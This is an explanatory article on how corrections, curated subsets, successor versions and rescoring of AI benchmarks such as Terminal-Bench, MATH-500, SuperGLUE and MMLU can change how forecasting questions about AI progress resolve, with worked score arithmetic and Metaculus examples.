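# Benchmark revisions, curated subsets and successor versions in the resolution of AI forecasts

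## How a benchmark score settles a forecast, and how the benchmark can change

In AI research, a benchmark is a standard test that different groups run on their systems to compare them. Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, described it as one or more datasets paired with a metric, adopted by researchers as a shared basis for comparing methods. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critical study of AI evaluation, still starts from their definition. The dataset consists of items, such as exam questions or programming tasks, usually with reference answers. The metric summarizes a system's results on the items as one number, most often the percentage solved. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by that number.

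Forecasters like such scores because anyone can check them. "Will AI become good at office work?" has no agreed answer, while a percentage on a published test either reaches some level by some day or does not. A forecasting question is a question about a future event with a deadline and a stated way to decide the answer. Here is an invented one, about an invented test of 100 office tasks:

> Will any AI system score at least 70% on ClerkBench by 31 December 2027? This question resolves Yes if the official ClerkBench leaderboard shows such a score on or before that date. Otherwise it resolves No.

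The 70% is the threshold, the score a system must reach for the question to resolve Yes. The last two sentences are the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide the answer, and the resolver is the person or body that applies them and declares the result. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose members submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy, only the site's administrators can resolve a question. On Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on the answer, anyone may propose an outcome after posting a bond, typically $750. If others dispute two proposals in a row, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the outcome. Both sites give the written rules priority over everything else. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, and Polymarket warns traders that the rules, not the market's title, define how a market resolves.

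The ClerkBench question depends on an unstated assumption that ClerkBench will be the same test in December 2027 as it was when the question opened. Metaculus cites the assumption that a data source will keep its method as one that question writers often leave out. If the assumption fails, the resolver can either choose a version and answer by it or annul the question. Annulment means closing the question without a Yes or No, so that forecasts go unscored or traders get their stakes back. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%, counting questions on all subjects and annulments for any cause.

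### Four kinds of change

Benchmark makers revise their tests when users report wrong answer keys, the best systems reach the top of the scale, or someone finds a bug in the grading code. The revisions fall into four kinds, which differ in what happens to the items, the scoring and the name.

| Kind of change | Items | Scoring | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correction:** a new edition that repairs or removes faulty items and aims to measure the same thing | Some change or disappear, the rest stay | Usually the same | Usually the same, often with a new version number |
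| **Curated subset:** a part of the benchmark, chosen by some rule such as human checking, with a score of its own | Fewer, with the wording of the remaining ones usually unchanged | Same method, smaller total | Old name plus a word or number |
| **Successor:** a new and usually harder benchmark that its makers present as the replacement | All or mostly new | Sometimes new as well | New name or new generation number |
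| **Rescoring:** a change in how results become a score | Unchanged | Changed | Often unchanged |

Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on tasks they carry out at a computer's command line. Its makers checked the tasks in version 2.0 before release, using human review and AI-assisted checks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues still found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). They repaired these tasks and released the corrected test as version 2.1 in 2026. In more than half of the 28, the grading code did not match the instructions. For example, the grading code for one task required the agent to leave a database file identical byte for byte, but the instructions did not mention this. Twelve tasks had become faulty after release because they relied on software packages, online services or web pages that had since changed. A test of this type can therefore change even when its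 maintainers don't edit it, and a correction may restore what it used to measure.

A curated subset leaves out doubtful items. This is quicker than repairing them and avoids arguments about the right fix, but Buchanan and colleagues point out that it increases precision at the expense of coverage. The remaining items may also be easier or harder on average than the full set, even if difficulty played no part in the selection. A successor version may share no items with the original, so 70% on one may not be comparable to 70% on the other.

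Rescoring is the hardest of the four to notice. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) reran only the grading, applying newer versions of the code to saved conversations from τ²-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers. In the banking part of the test, a fix that the maintainers had announced moved one model, gemini-3-flash, from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 entries. Liu also found a bug in the regrading command that cut four saved telecom scores by 59 to 82 points while still printing a normal-looking result. This is a risk for forecasting questions because a leaderboard collects entries over many months, so scores from February and July can appear in the same column even though different grading code produced them.

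A benchmark's name does not reliably show which kind of change its makers have made. Terminal-Bench 2.1 corrected version 2.0, while other makers have used a new number for an entirely new test. Some maintainers track changes carefully. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, describes dated releases that nobody edits afterwards. Each correction gets a new release, and the paper advises readers to compare results only within a single release. Forecasters have encountered all four kinds of change in better-known tests, including GLUE, MATH, SWE-bench, the ARC-AGI series and FrontierMath.

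### How far a change can move a score

Suppose that no system can pass 20 of ClerkBench's 100 tasks, perhaps because the answer key is wrong or a necessary file is missing. A system attempts all 100 tasks and solves 60, so its score is 60%. The makers then discover the faults and delete the 20 tasks. The system has still solved the same 60 tasks, but now out of 80, so its score is 75%. With the threshold at 70%, the invented question resolves No on the old edition and Yes on the corrected one.

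The old edition also capped scores at 80%, because even a perfect system could solve only the 80 sound tasks. A question with a threshold of 85% could therefore never have resolved Yes. Lower thresholds were stricter than they looked, because to score 70% a system had to solve 70 of the 80 sound tasks, or 87.5% of them.

The arithmetic behind the example is a weighted average. Let w be the share of items that the revision keeps. Then

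S_full = w × S_kept + (1 − w) × S_removed

where S_full is the score on the whole old test, S_kept the score on the items that stay and S_removed the score on the items that go. For ClerkBench this gives 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 0% = 60%. Subtracting S_full from S_kept shows how much the score moves:

S_kept − S_full = (1 − w) × (S_kept − S_removed)

The score changes by the share of items removed, multiplied by the difference between the system's scores on the kept and the removed items. For ClerkBench that is 0.2 × 75 points, or 15 points. If the system had done equally well on both groups, its score would have stayed the same however many tasks were removed. If the removed tasks had been the easy ones, or ones that a careless grader passed too readily, the score would have fallen. Because the two scores can differ by at most 100 points, removing a fifth of a test can move a score by at most 20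 points in either direction. That bound is useful when a benchmark's maker has announced how many items it dropped but has not yet published new scores.

Repairing items leads to a slightly different sum. The total stays at 100, the 80 sound tasks contribute what they did before, and the change comes entirely from the other 20:

S_new − S_old = (1 − w) × (S_repaired − S_faulty)

Here w is the share of items left unchanged, and the last two terms are the system's scores on the other items after and before the repair. On a repaired ClerkBench, the system from the example starts with 60 solved tasks and must solve ten of the 20 repaired ones to reach 70%. Someone has to run the system again to find out whether it does. If the tasks are deleted instead, anyone with the task-by-task results can compute the new score without another run.

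The changes in Terminal-Bench scores stayed within the bound. The repairs touched 31% of its tasks, so they could have moved a score by up to 31 points, apart from random variation between runs. When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, the largest shift was about 12 points. Most of the gain came from five tasks on which the old grading code had often rejected valid solutions. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. Some repairs had made the grading stricter, and most of the repaired tasks were hard, so agents that rarely solve hard tasks gained little when those tasks became solvable.

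These formulas assume that every item counts equally and that the scoring stays the same. They don't apply to a successor with new items, or to a rescoring that gives partial credit in a new way. In those cases, someone has to get the same system's score under both versions. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends that maintainers run a common set of "anchor" systems on the old and new configurations whenever they want scores to remain comparable.

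### The disputed range

A revision can move every score on a leaderboard and still leave a given forecasting question untouched. What counts is where the threshold lies. If a system scores S_old on one version and a higher S_new on the other, the choice of version decides the answer only for a threshold T with

S_old < T ≤ S_new

These thresholds form the disputed range. The second sign allows equality because the question asks for "at least" T. If the revision lowers the score, the two scores swap places. For ClerkBench, the disputed range runs from just above 60% up to 75%. A threshold of 50% gives Yes on both editions and one of 80% gives No on both, so only a question with a threshold in the disputed range needs a ruling on the version.

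A small revision to a benchmark can reverse the answer to a forecasting question. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) ran GPT-4 on the original and corrected editions of WorkBench, which tests AI agents on office tasks such as email and scheduling. GPT-4 scored 49% on the original and 57% on the corrected edition. The corrections changed the wording or answer key of 56 of the 690 tasks, about 8%, or about 14% if changes to the data and grading are included. A question asking whether GPT-4 would score at least 50% would have resolved differently depending on the edition used.

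Many questions cover "any AI system", so the relevant scores are the best on each version, which may belong to different systems. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, climbed three places after the repairs. For these questions, the disputed range lies between the top score on the old version and the top score on the new one, and a forecaster who follows only the old version's leader may get it wrong.

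### What a reversed answer changes

On Polymarket, a prediction market, each winning token pays $1 and each losing token pays nothing. Someone who buys 1,000 Yes tokens on the ClerkBench question at 40 cents each spends $400. They get back $1,000 if the resolver uses the corrected edition and nothing if the resolver uses the old one.

Where no money is at stake, an unfavorable resolution hurts the forecaster's accuracy record instead. In Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the question resolves Yes and loses 132 if it resolves No. (The figures follow from 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the forecaster's probability for the outcome that occurred.) The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines another common measure, the Brier score, as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No, averaged over all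 the questions. Lower scores are better. The same 80% forecast has a Brier score of 0.04 after a Yes and 0.64 after a No. A forecaster who judged the progress of AI correctly can still score badly because of a decision about test maintenance, and a platform that ranks its members by such scores then rewards guesses about what benchmark makers will do. One question has little effect on a long record, but several questions on the same benchmark can all go wrong together.

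The third effect is on what people later believe about AI. A resolved question produces a short statement, such as "no system reached 70% on ClerkBench by the end of 2027", which readers may take as evidence of slow progress even though the system passed the corrected test. Readers can just as easily make the opposite error if a question follows the current edition, because its answer can change to Yes on the day the makers publish a correction, without any new system. Styles and Miller describe GPT-4's eight-point gain on WorkBench as "the benchmark getting fairer, not the model getting smarter". They advise readers to keep that gain in mind when comparing a 2026 result with one from 2024, and the comparison they trust is between models tested on the 2026 edition.

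## GLUE to SuperGLUE and MATH to MATH-500, a harder replacement and a random sample

GLUE is a test of English comprehension from 2018. SuperGLUE replaced it in 2019 with mostly new and harder tasks, which delayed the date when AI reached the human baseline by almost 19 months. MATH, a set of competition problems from 2021, kept its problems, but in 2023 OpenAI researchers set aside a random 500 of the 5,000 test problems, and many later scores labelled "MATH" come from those 500 alone. Using the smaller set typically shifts a score by a point or two, which matters only close to a threshold. All of these tests have long been too easy for leading systems, so the scores below are historical.

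### GLUE and its human baseline

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine tasks built from existing datasets. In one, a system decides whether a sentence is acceptable English, and in another, whether a line from a movie review is positive. In three more, it judges how close two sentences or questions are in meaning. The other four are inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One of these, WNLI, uses pronoun puzzles from the Winograd Schema Challenge. In one puzzle of this type, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the system has to work out that "they" means the councilmen.

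The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores, so WNLI, with 146 test items, counts as much as a task about duplicate questions on Quora, which has 391,000.

*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) added a human baseline for the whole test a year later. Crowd workers received brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, and five of them then labeled each item in a random sample of up to 500 per task. Their majority answers scored 87.1, while the best system had scored 83.9 as of 24 May 2019. On 6 June, Microsoft's MT-DNN passed the human baseline with 87.6.

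Most of that gain came from WNLI. Earlier systems had done no better on it than a program that always gives the more common answer, which scores 65.1. Microsoft's new method reached 89.0. That is about 35 more correct answers out of 146, and it added 2.7 points to the nine-task average. With the old WNLI score, MT-DNN would have finished at about 84.9, below the human figure.

The human baseline could easily have been higher. Nangia and Bowman called it conservative. Their crowd workers scored 66.4 on the task of judging whether sentences are acceptable English, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. With the students' score, the human average rises to about 87.6, level with MT-DNN. Models would then have passed the baseline at most a month later, because the best GLUE score had reached 88.4 by early July.

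GLUE was also corrected slightly without a change of name. An early release of QNLI, a task in which systems judge whether a sentence answers a question, had a flaw that let systems treat it as an easier task than intended, so GLUE's makers released a corrected version. Nangia and Bowman had already collected their human answers on the old version, so the human average of 87.1 combines an old QNLI score with eight others. The effect is probably slight, because the larger version of BERT, a language model from Google, gained 1.6 points on the new QNLI test set, which adds less than 0.2 points to the overall average.

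### What SuperGLUE kept and what it changed

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced GLUE because GLUE had little room left to show progress. By early July 2019, the best system scored 1.3 points above the human average on GLUE and beat people on four of its nine tasks. Wang and colleagues asked other researchers to propose new tasks and received about 30 proposals. They excluded those with unsuitable licenses or formats, tested the rest on BERT and human workers, and dropped any that were too hard for people without extensive training or too easy for BERT. The wide gap between people and machines on the new test was partly a result of this selection.

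SuperGLUE has eight tasks, two of them from GLUE. RTE, in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, kept its data and format. The Winograd puzzles took a new form, in which the system decides whether a marked pronoun refers to a marked noun. Human workers scored 95.9 on the GLUE form and 100 on the new one. The six new tasks include answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, choosing the cause or effect of an event, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

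| | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 9 | 8 |
| Human baseline | 87.1 | 89.8 |
| BERT (2018) | 80.5 | 69.0 |
| DeBERTa ensemble (January 2021) | 90.8 | 90.3 |
| First system above the human baseline | 6 June 2019 | 30 December 2020 |

BERT scored 11.5 points lower on SuperGLUE than on GLUE. DeBERTa, a later Microsoft model, scored only half a point lower, according to company figures relayed by the technology site Gilbane. Subtracting a fixed number of points therefore cannot convert a GLUE threshold into a SuperGLUE threshold. A resolver who used BERT's drop would convert 85% on GLUE to 73.5% on SuperGLUE, while one who used DeBERTa's would get 84.5%.

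### "Reaches the human baseline" on both tests

A threshold defined by human performance is easier to transfer, since each test has its own baseline, but GLUE and SuperGLUE still give very different dates. On GLUE, the question "When will AI reach the human baseline?" would resolve to 6 June 2019. Barnett (2020) put a real question about SuperGLUE with almost that wording, *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline*, to Metaculus forecasters in August 2020. It resolved to 30 December 2020, 573 days (almost 19 months) after the GLUE date.

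Press reports put the event a few days later. Synced's *Microsoft DeBERTa Tops Human Performance on SuperGLUE NLU Benchmark*, dated 6 January 2021, placed it in that week. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* credited the result to two systems, DeBERTa and Google's T5 + Meena, as of early January. The choice of date changes the delay by about a week.

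Because of the delay, a yes-or-no question with any deadline from 6 June 2019 to 29 December 2020 resolves Yes on GLUE and No on SuperGLUE. A successor clause, which transfers a question to a replacement benchmark if one appears, could have changed the answer from Yes to No. The SuperGLUE paper first came out in May 2019, weeks before MT-DNN passed the GLUE baseline, so a clause that applied from the day of publication would have moved the question just before it resolved Yes.

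There appears to be no Metaculus question on the original GLUE. One reason may be that its human baseline was public for such a short time before a system passed it. Besides Barnett's question, at least three others named SuperGLUE:

- Forecasters on Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019) gave an 85% probability that a model would average 90% or more by then. The question resolved No. DeBERTa's 90.3 came eight months later, and because it belonged to an ensemble, a resolver would also have had to decide whether it counted as a "single" model.
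- For Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be on 2021-06-14?* (2020), the community forecast was 90.5 and the result was 90.4.
- Metaculus' *When will AI achieve superhuman few-shot performance on SuperGLUE?* (2020) added a condition on method. "Few-shot" means that the model sees only a handful of examples of each task instead of training on thousands. The question closed to forecasts at the end of 2021 with a median of 30 June 2023, and its scheduled resolution date is 31 December 2029.

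The community was too optimistic about the May 2020 deadline and then slightly too pessimistic on Barnett's question, where its forecast of 11 March 2021 was ten weeks too late. All four questions named SuperGLUE from the start, so none had to switch from GLUE. A switch would have delayed resolution by 19 months, but no forecaster is known to have been affected by one.

### How 500 problems came to stand for MATH

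*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects and five difficulty levels. Each has one final answer, such as a fraction. A program standardizes the notation and marks a response correct only if it matches that answer.

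The subset of 500 was a by-product of an experiment on training. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested whether feedback on every step of a solution works better than feedback on the final answer alone. The team paid people to rate the steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4, and collected 800,000 ratings on 75,000 solutions. Because the 7,500 training problems seemed so few that a model might learn their peculiarities instead of a general skill, the team moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training data and kept the other 500 for evaluation. They chose the 500 uniformly at random, so a problem's subject and difficulty did not affect its chance of selection.

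Other researchers call the remaining set MATH-500. Lightman and colleagues drew its problems at random, whereas human reviewers decided which coding tasks to keep in subsets such as SWE-bench Verified. On average over many random draws, a system's score on 500 problems equals its score on all 5,000, but this particular draw may be somewhat easier or harder than the full test.

OpenAI published the ratings as a dataset called PRM800K, which includes the 4,500 test problems left out of MATH-500, along with worked solutions. A model trained on PRM800K has already seen 90% of the official MATH test, so only its score on the 500 measures how it handles new problems. A forecasting question that requires all 5,000 problems might therefore get a less trustworthy number despite the larger sample.

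### When the luck of the draw decides

The standard error gives the typical size of the chance difference between a score on a sample and the score on the pool it came from. For a system that solves a share p of the problems in a very large pool, the standard error on n random problems is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At a score of 90%, p is 0.9, so the standard error with 500 problems is √(0.09 / 500), or 1.34 percentage points. With 5,000 problems it is 0.42 points. Ten times as many problems reduce the error by a factor of about three, because n is under the square root.

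These figures treat both sets as samples of all the competition problems that someone might have collected. A resolver may only need to know how far a MATH-500 score could be from the score on the full set of 5,000 test problems. That error is a little smaller, about 1.27 points, because the 500 problems are a tenth of the full test.

The table gives the chance that a system meets a forecast question's threshold of "at least 90%" on 500 randomly drawn problems, given its score on all 5,000. The calculation uses a normal approximation with the smaller error.

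| Score on all 5,000 | Answer on the full test | Chance of Yes on 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | No | 8% |
| 89% | No | 25% |
| 90% | Yes | 53% |
| 91% | Yes | 82% |
| 92% | Yes | 97% |

A system one point below the threshold on the full test has a one-in-four chance of passing on the sample. A system that scores 93% or more on the full test would be very unlikely to fail on the sample.

Running the system again does not remove this error, because everyone who reports a MATH-500 score uses the same 500 problems. If those problems are easier than the full set, they are easier in every run and probably for most systems. Using the same problems makes comparisons between two models on MATH-500 more reliable than the standard error implies, but it does not help when comparing one model's score with a fixed threshold. A model's score also varies from run to run, and repeated runs can reduce that separate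 error.

Human baselines also have sampling error. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticizes the SuperGLUE baseline as unreliable, partly because some of the human scores come from random samples of 100 items. A score of 90% on 100 items has a standard error of 3 points. If all eight tasks had samples of that size, the average would still have a standard error of about 1 point, twice DeBERTa's half-point margin over the human baseline. The December 2020 date therefore depends partly on which items the human workers happened to see.

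### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Forecasts about MATH began before the 500-problem set existed. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had helped create MATH, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The contest covered four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams later used in Metaculus's question on general AI. Forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. The highest known score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasts for MATH were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025.

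*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the outcome for June 2022 was 50.3%, far in the tail of the forecasters' distribution. The result came from Minerva, a model Google released on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic. No revision of MATH has had as large an effect as that one-day change would have had.

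Like Hypermind's forecasters, two other groups underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of performance in 2026. The 50.3% score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. In another tournament held in 2022, experienced general forecasters initially saw only a 5% chance that the 2024 score would exceed 55%.

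The next outcome did come from the 500 problems. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, recorded 69.6% for June 2023, a score he took from Lightman and colleagues. They had GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each problem and compared three ways of choosing a final answer:

| Way of choosing among the solutions | Score on the 500 problems |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 69.6% |
| A second model trained to judge final answers | 72.4% |
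| A second model trained on the human ratings of each step | 78.2% |

Steinhardt disqualified the improvement over choosing the most common answer because the contest forbade training on the test set, and the human ratings in the training data covered 4,500 MATH test problems. The model behind the 78.2% had not trained on the 500 problems used to score it, so the score fairly measured its performance on new problems, but the rule applied to the whole test set. The decision lowered the outcome by 8.6 points, while the error from using 500 problems instead of 5,000 is only about 2 points at that level.

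Two points could still have mattered if the contest had asked whether any system would reach 70% by June 2023. A score of 69.6% is 348 problems out of 500, two problems short of 70%, so the answer would have been No, although the same system might well have passed on the full test. The contest asked for a number instead, so a small error in the score meant only a small error in the outcome. The 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast, and the Metaculus community's forecast was similar. Two more points would not have changed his view that both forecasts had done reasonably well.

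One reader of the 2023 post pointed to a later result of 84.3%, from GPT-4 with a tool for writing and running code, and found nothing in the text of Metaculus's MATH question that excluded it. Another commenter, who had helped collect the human results for MATH, replied that the question was meant for systems without a calculator. This commenter had stated the restriction in an early 2022 comment on a Metaculus question about MATH. The gap between 69.6% and 84.3% is about seven times the sampling error.

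### Which problems later scores used

After 2023, "MATH" could refer to either the full test or MATH-500. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public repository of test code and results, lists scores for several dozen models in a single column headed "MATH". OpenAI explains in a footnote that it used MATH-500 for "anything on or after o1", its reasoning model of late 2024, and the full test for its earlier models. The footnote gives no calendar date, and the table does not show which set each score comes from. A GPT-4o edition dated 20 November 2024, close to the release of o1, could have been tested on either. For other companies' models, the table repeats reported scores without naming the problem set.

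The switch to MATH-500 explains very little of the progress in that column. The best GPT-4o edition scored 76.6% and o1 scored 96.4%, a gap of almost 20 points, of which the random choice of problems accounts for one or two. However, o1-mini would have made a question with a 90% threshold hard to resolve. It scored exactly 90.0% on MATH-500, or 450 problems out of 500 if OpenAI ran the test once. One more wrong answer would have changed the result, and its score on the full MATH test could have been on either side of the threshold. o1 would have settled the question, because it was well above 90% on any reasonable estimate.

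OpenAI's table gives a rough comparison for the last two dates of Steinhardt's contest. Among models dated before 30 June 2024, the highest score was 76.6% on the full test, while the 2021 forecast was 31%. By July 2025, when OpenAI stopped adding models, the highest score was 98.2% on MATH-500, by o4-mini in its strongest setting. The forecast for June 2025 was 52%. Other developers may have had higher scores, but the forecasts were already too low by far more than the choice of problem set or sampling error could explain. Sampling error does hide the differences between the top models. For example, o3 in its standard setting scored 97.8%, only two problems behind o4-mini.

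Forecasters sometimes confuse MATH-500 with *MATH Level 5*, another subset of MATH. The research organization Epoch AI used only problems from the hardest of the five levels for this set, because models had not yet reached the top of the scale there. MATH-500 includes easy problems in roughly the same proportion as the full test, so scores on Level 5 should be lower, and the standard error does not measure that gap. A question about "90% on MATH" could therefore refer to any of three sets of problems, and only the full test and MATH-500 should give nearly the same score.

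The full test has also become harder to obtain. The Art of Problem Solving, a company that teaches competition mathematics, filed a copyright notice against the dataset. By 16 January 2025 the original was no longer available on Hugging Face, where many researchers had downloaded it, according to *MATH*, a page in the UK government's documentation of AI tests. A question tied to the original 5,000 problems would still have been clear, but a resolver checking a new model would first have had to find a copy.

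## MMLU in Metaculus's question on general AI

MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from college chemistry to virology, and roughly one question in fifteen is faulty. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, but MMLU has no universally accepted corrected edition. Metaculus uses MMLU in its question on when the first general AI system will appear. An earlier version of that question required at least 75% in every subject, which even a system with perfect knowledge would probably have missed in virology. By February 2026 the question required only a 90% average, which such a system could exceed by a few points.

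### Two versions of the condition

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who later made the MATH benchmark, introduced MMLU in 2020 in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored almost 20 percentage points higher than that.

The Metaculus question is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" To count, a single system must meet four conditions. It must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from human participants, and assemble a model car from written instructions. It must also reach required scores on MMLU and on APPS, a set of programming problems.

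Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves the question's text from 26 February 2026. The MMLU condition required "at least 90% mean accuracy across all tasks" in the dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, and linked to their paper without specifying an edition. The wording was the same in the 15 March copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

The older wording still appears on Manifold, a play-money prediction site. Its market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies an earlier version of the Metaculus criteria, which required 75% accuracy in every task as well as the 90% average. A commenter on another Manifold market, *In what year will we have AGI*, summarized the condition the same way.

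The Manifold copy also includes a promise to resolve by the same criteria as the original, which conflicts with the copied text now that Metaculus has edited its question. For example, a system that averages 92% but scores 60% in virology would meet the MMLU condition on Metaculus and would fail the one printed on Manifold. MMLU itself did not change, but editing the question creates the same problem as editing the test.

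A system must meet all four conditions, so the MMLU score determines the date only if it is the last condition to be met. A condition that is slightly too easy may therefore not change the date. But if a condition is impossible to meet, the question can never resolve to a date.

### How the audit found the errors

Graduate and undergraduate students helped collect MMLU's questions from free online sources, and its makers documented little of the process. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. The experts first judged whether each question and its options were clear. If so, they looked for the right answer and compared it with the key. They could mark a question as having no correct option, several correct options or a wrong answer in the key. When they could find the original exam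 or textbook, they used it to confirm the error.

"Are We Done with MMLU?" reports faults in more than 9% of the questions checked and estimates a rate of 6.49% for the whole test. The figures differ because the sample gives every subject equal weight, while the full test has far more questions on some subjects than on others.

The error rate in virology was 57%. Many of the wrong answers there are to simple questions, such as how to describe a pandemic, and Gema and colleagues suspect that someone miscopied the answers from a textbook. In other subjects, one econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include, and many law questions don't specify that they are about US law.

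The 57% depends partly on judgment. Three annotators checked the virology questions independently, and their agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. On the formal logic questions, they agreed completely about which were faulty.

### The highest virology score a correct system could expect

A system that always gives the true answer loses a point whenever the key is wrong. On other faulty questions it may still match the key, for example by guessing what an unclear question meant. The table gives two estimates of its score on 100 virology questions with the faults that Gema and colleagues found. In the cautious estimate, the system matches the key half the time when two options are right, and a quarter of the time on unclear and other faulty questions. In the generous estimate, it misses only the questions with a wrong key.

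| Virology questions | Number | Cautious estimate | Generous estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Wrong answer in the key | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Several correct options | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Unclear question | 14 | 3.5 | 14 |
| Other faults | 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| **Total** | **100** | **50** | **67** |

The expected score of a fully correct system is therefore between 50% and 67%. To reach 75%, it would need 32 percentage points from the faulty questions, but only 24 points' worth of them have an answer key it could match. The audit also gives a slightly lower figure for wrong keys, 30%, which would raise the upper estimate to 70%.

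With a sample of 100 questions, the standard error on the share of wrong keys is almost 5 points, so the true share in virology could be 25% or a little less. Even then, the system would pass only if it matched the key on nearly all the other faulty questions.

The best models of 2024 were already close to this ceiling. Gema and colleagues found that ten leading models from HELM, a public leaderboard, scored 55% to 60% on all virology questions and 86% to 93% on the sound ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on the full set, below the 75% threshold, and 91% on the sound questions, above it.

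College chemistry was an obstacle as well as virology. Only three of the ten models reached 75% in college chemistry even on the sound questions, so most of them would have failed the older condition on a test without errors too. It is hard to establish whether today's models would still fail in any subject except virology, because developers now generally report only the average and there appears to be no comparable table of scores by subject for the models of 2026.

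A score above the ceiling would suggest that a model had memorized the test. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues see this as possible evidence of memorization, since a model that works out the true answer should not arrive at a mistaken one in the key. A high enough threshold rewards only that kind of memorization. To get a perfect score without it, a system would have to be wrong wherever the key is. The few traders in the Manifold market *Will a text model achieve 100% performance on the MMLU* put the chance of a perfect score by June 2028 at 28%.

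### Why a minimum in every subject is riskier than an average

Let e be the share of faulty questions in a subject, and g the share of those on which a correct system still happens to match the key. The highest score the system can expect in that subject is

ceiling = 1 − e × (1 − g)

The highest average a system can reach depends on the mean of e over all 57 subjects. Whether it can reach a minimum score in every subject depends only on the subject with the lowest ceiling, which is virology. If a system that answers correctly scores 50% in virology instead of 100%, its average falls by 50/57, or about 0.9 points, but it fails a condition that requires 75% in every subject.

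Having 57 subjects makes a failure of this type much more likely. Suppose each subject has a 1% chance, independently of the others, of containing enough errors to make a score of 75% impossible. The chance that at least one subject does is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁷, or 44%. Someone writing a question could check a dozen subjects, find nothing wrong and still set an impossible condition.

The 90% average is safer, but it leaves less room than the overall error rate suggests. "Mean accuracy across all tasks" most naturally means every subject counts equally, so the relevant error rate is the one above 9%, not the overall 6.49%. A correct system would score just under 91% if it missed every faulty question and about 94% if it matched the key on a third of them. If every question counted equally instead, it would score 93.5% even if it missed all the faulty ones, so a resolver might have to decide which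 average to use for a system close to 90%.

Hypermind's forecasters had badly underestimated MMLU progress by June 2022, when the best score was 67.5%, so Metaculus asked its own community about the following years in *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*. The version titled *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* shows a result of 86.4%, against a median forecast of 86.6%. Settling it required only the average score, which is easy to look up, and not the scores for individual subjects such as virology.

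Lawrence's (2023) MMLU question, *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance*, specified the test method as well as the score to beat. Metaculus annulled the question in September 2025, after the community's median date had passed.

### What MMLU-Redux and MMLU-Pro would do to the condition

Gema and colleagues released their checked questions as MMLU-Redux. It keeps all 57 subjects, so either version of the Metaculus condition could apply to it. If a resolver counted only the questions without errors, a correct system could score 100% on that curated subset, and the older 75% minimum would become reachable in virology.

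Only 43 of the subset's virology questions are sound, so scores on them are imprecise. A system would need to answer 33 correctly to reach 75%, and at a true accuracy of 90% the standard error is 4.6 points. With so few questions, a small difference in score can also change a model's rank a lot. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, rose from 16th place on the full virology test to a tie for first on the sound questions, with 93%. The models in fifth place scored 91%, a difference of one correct answer.

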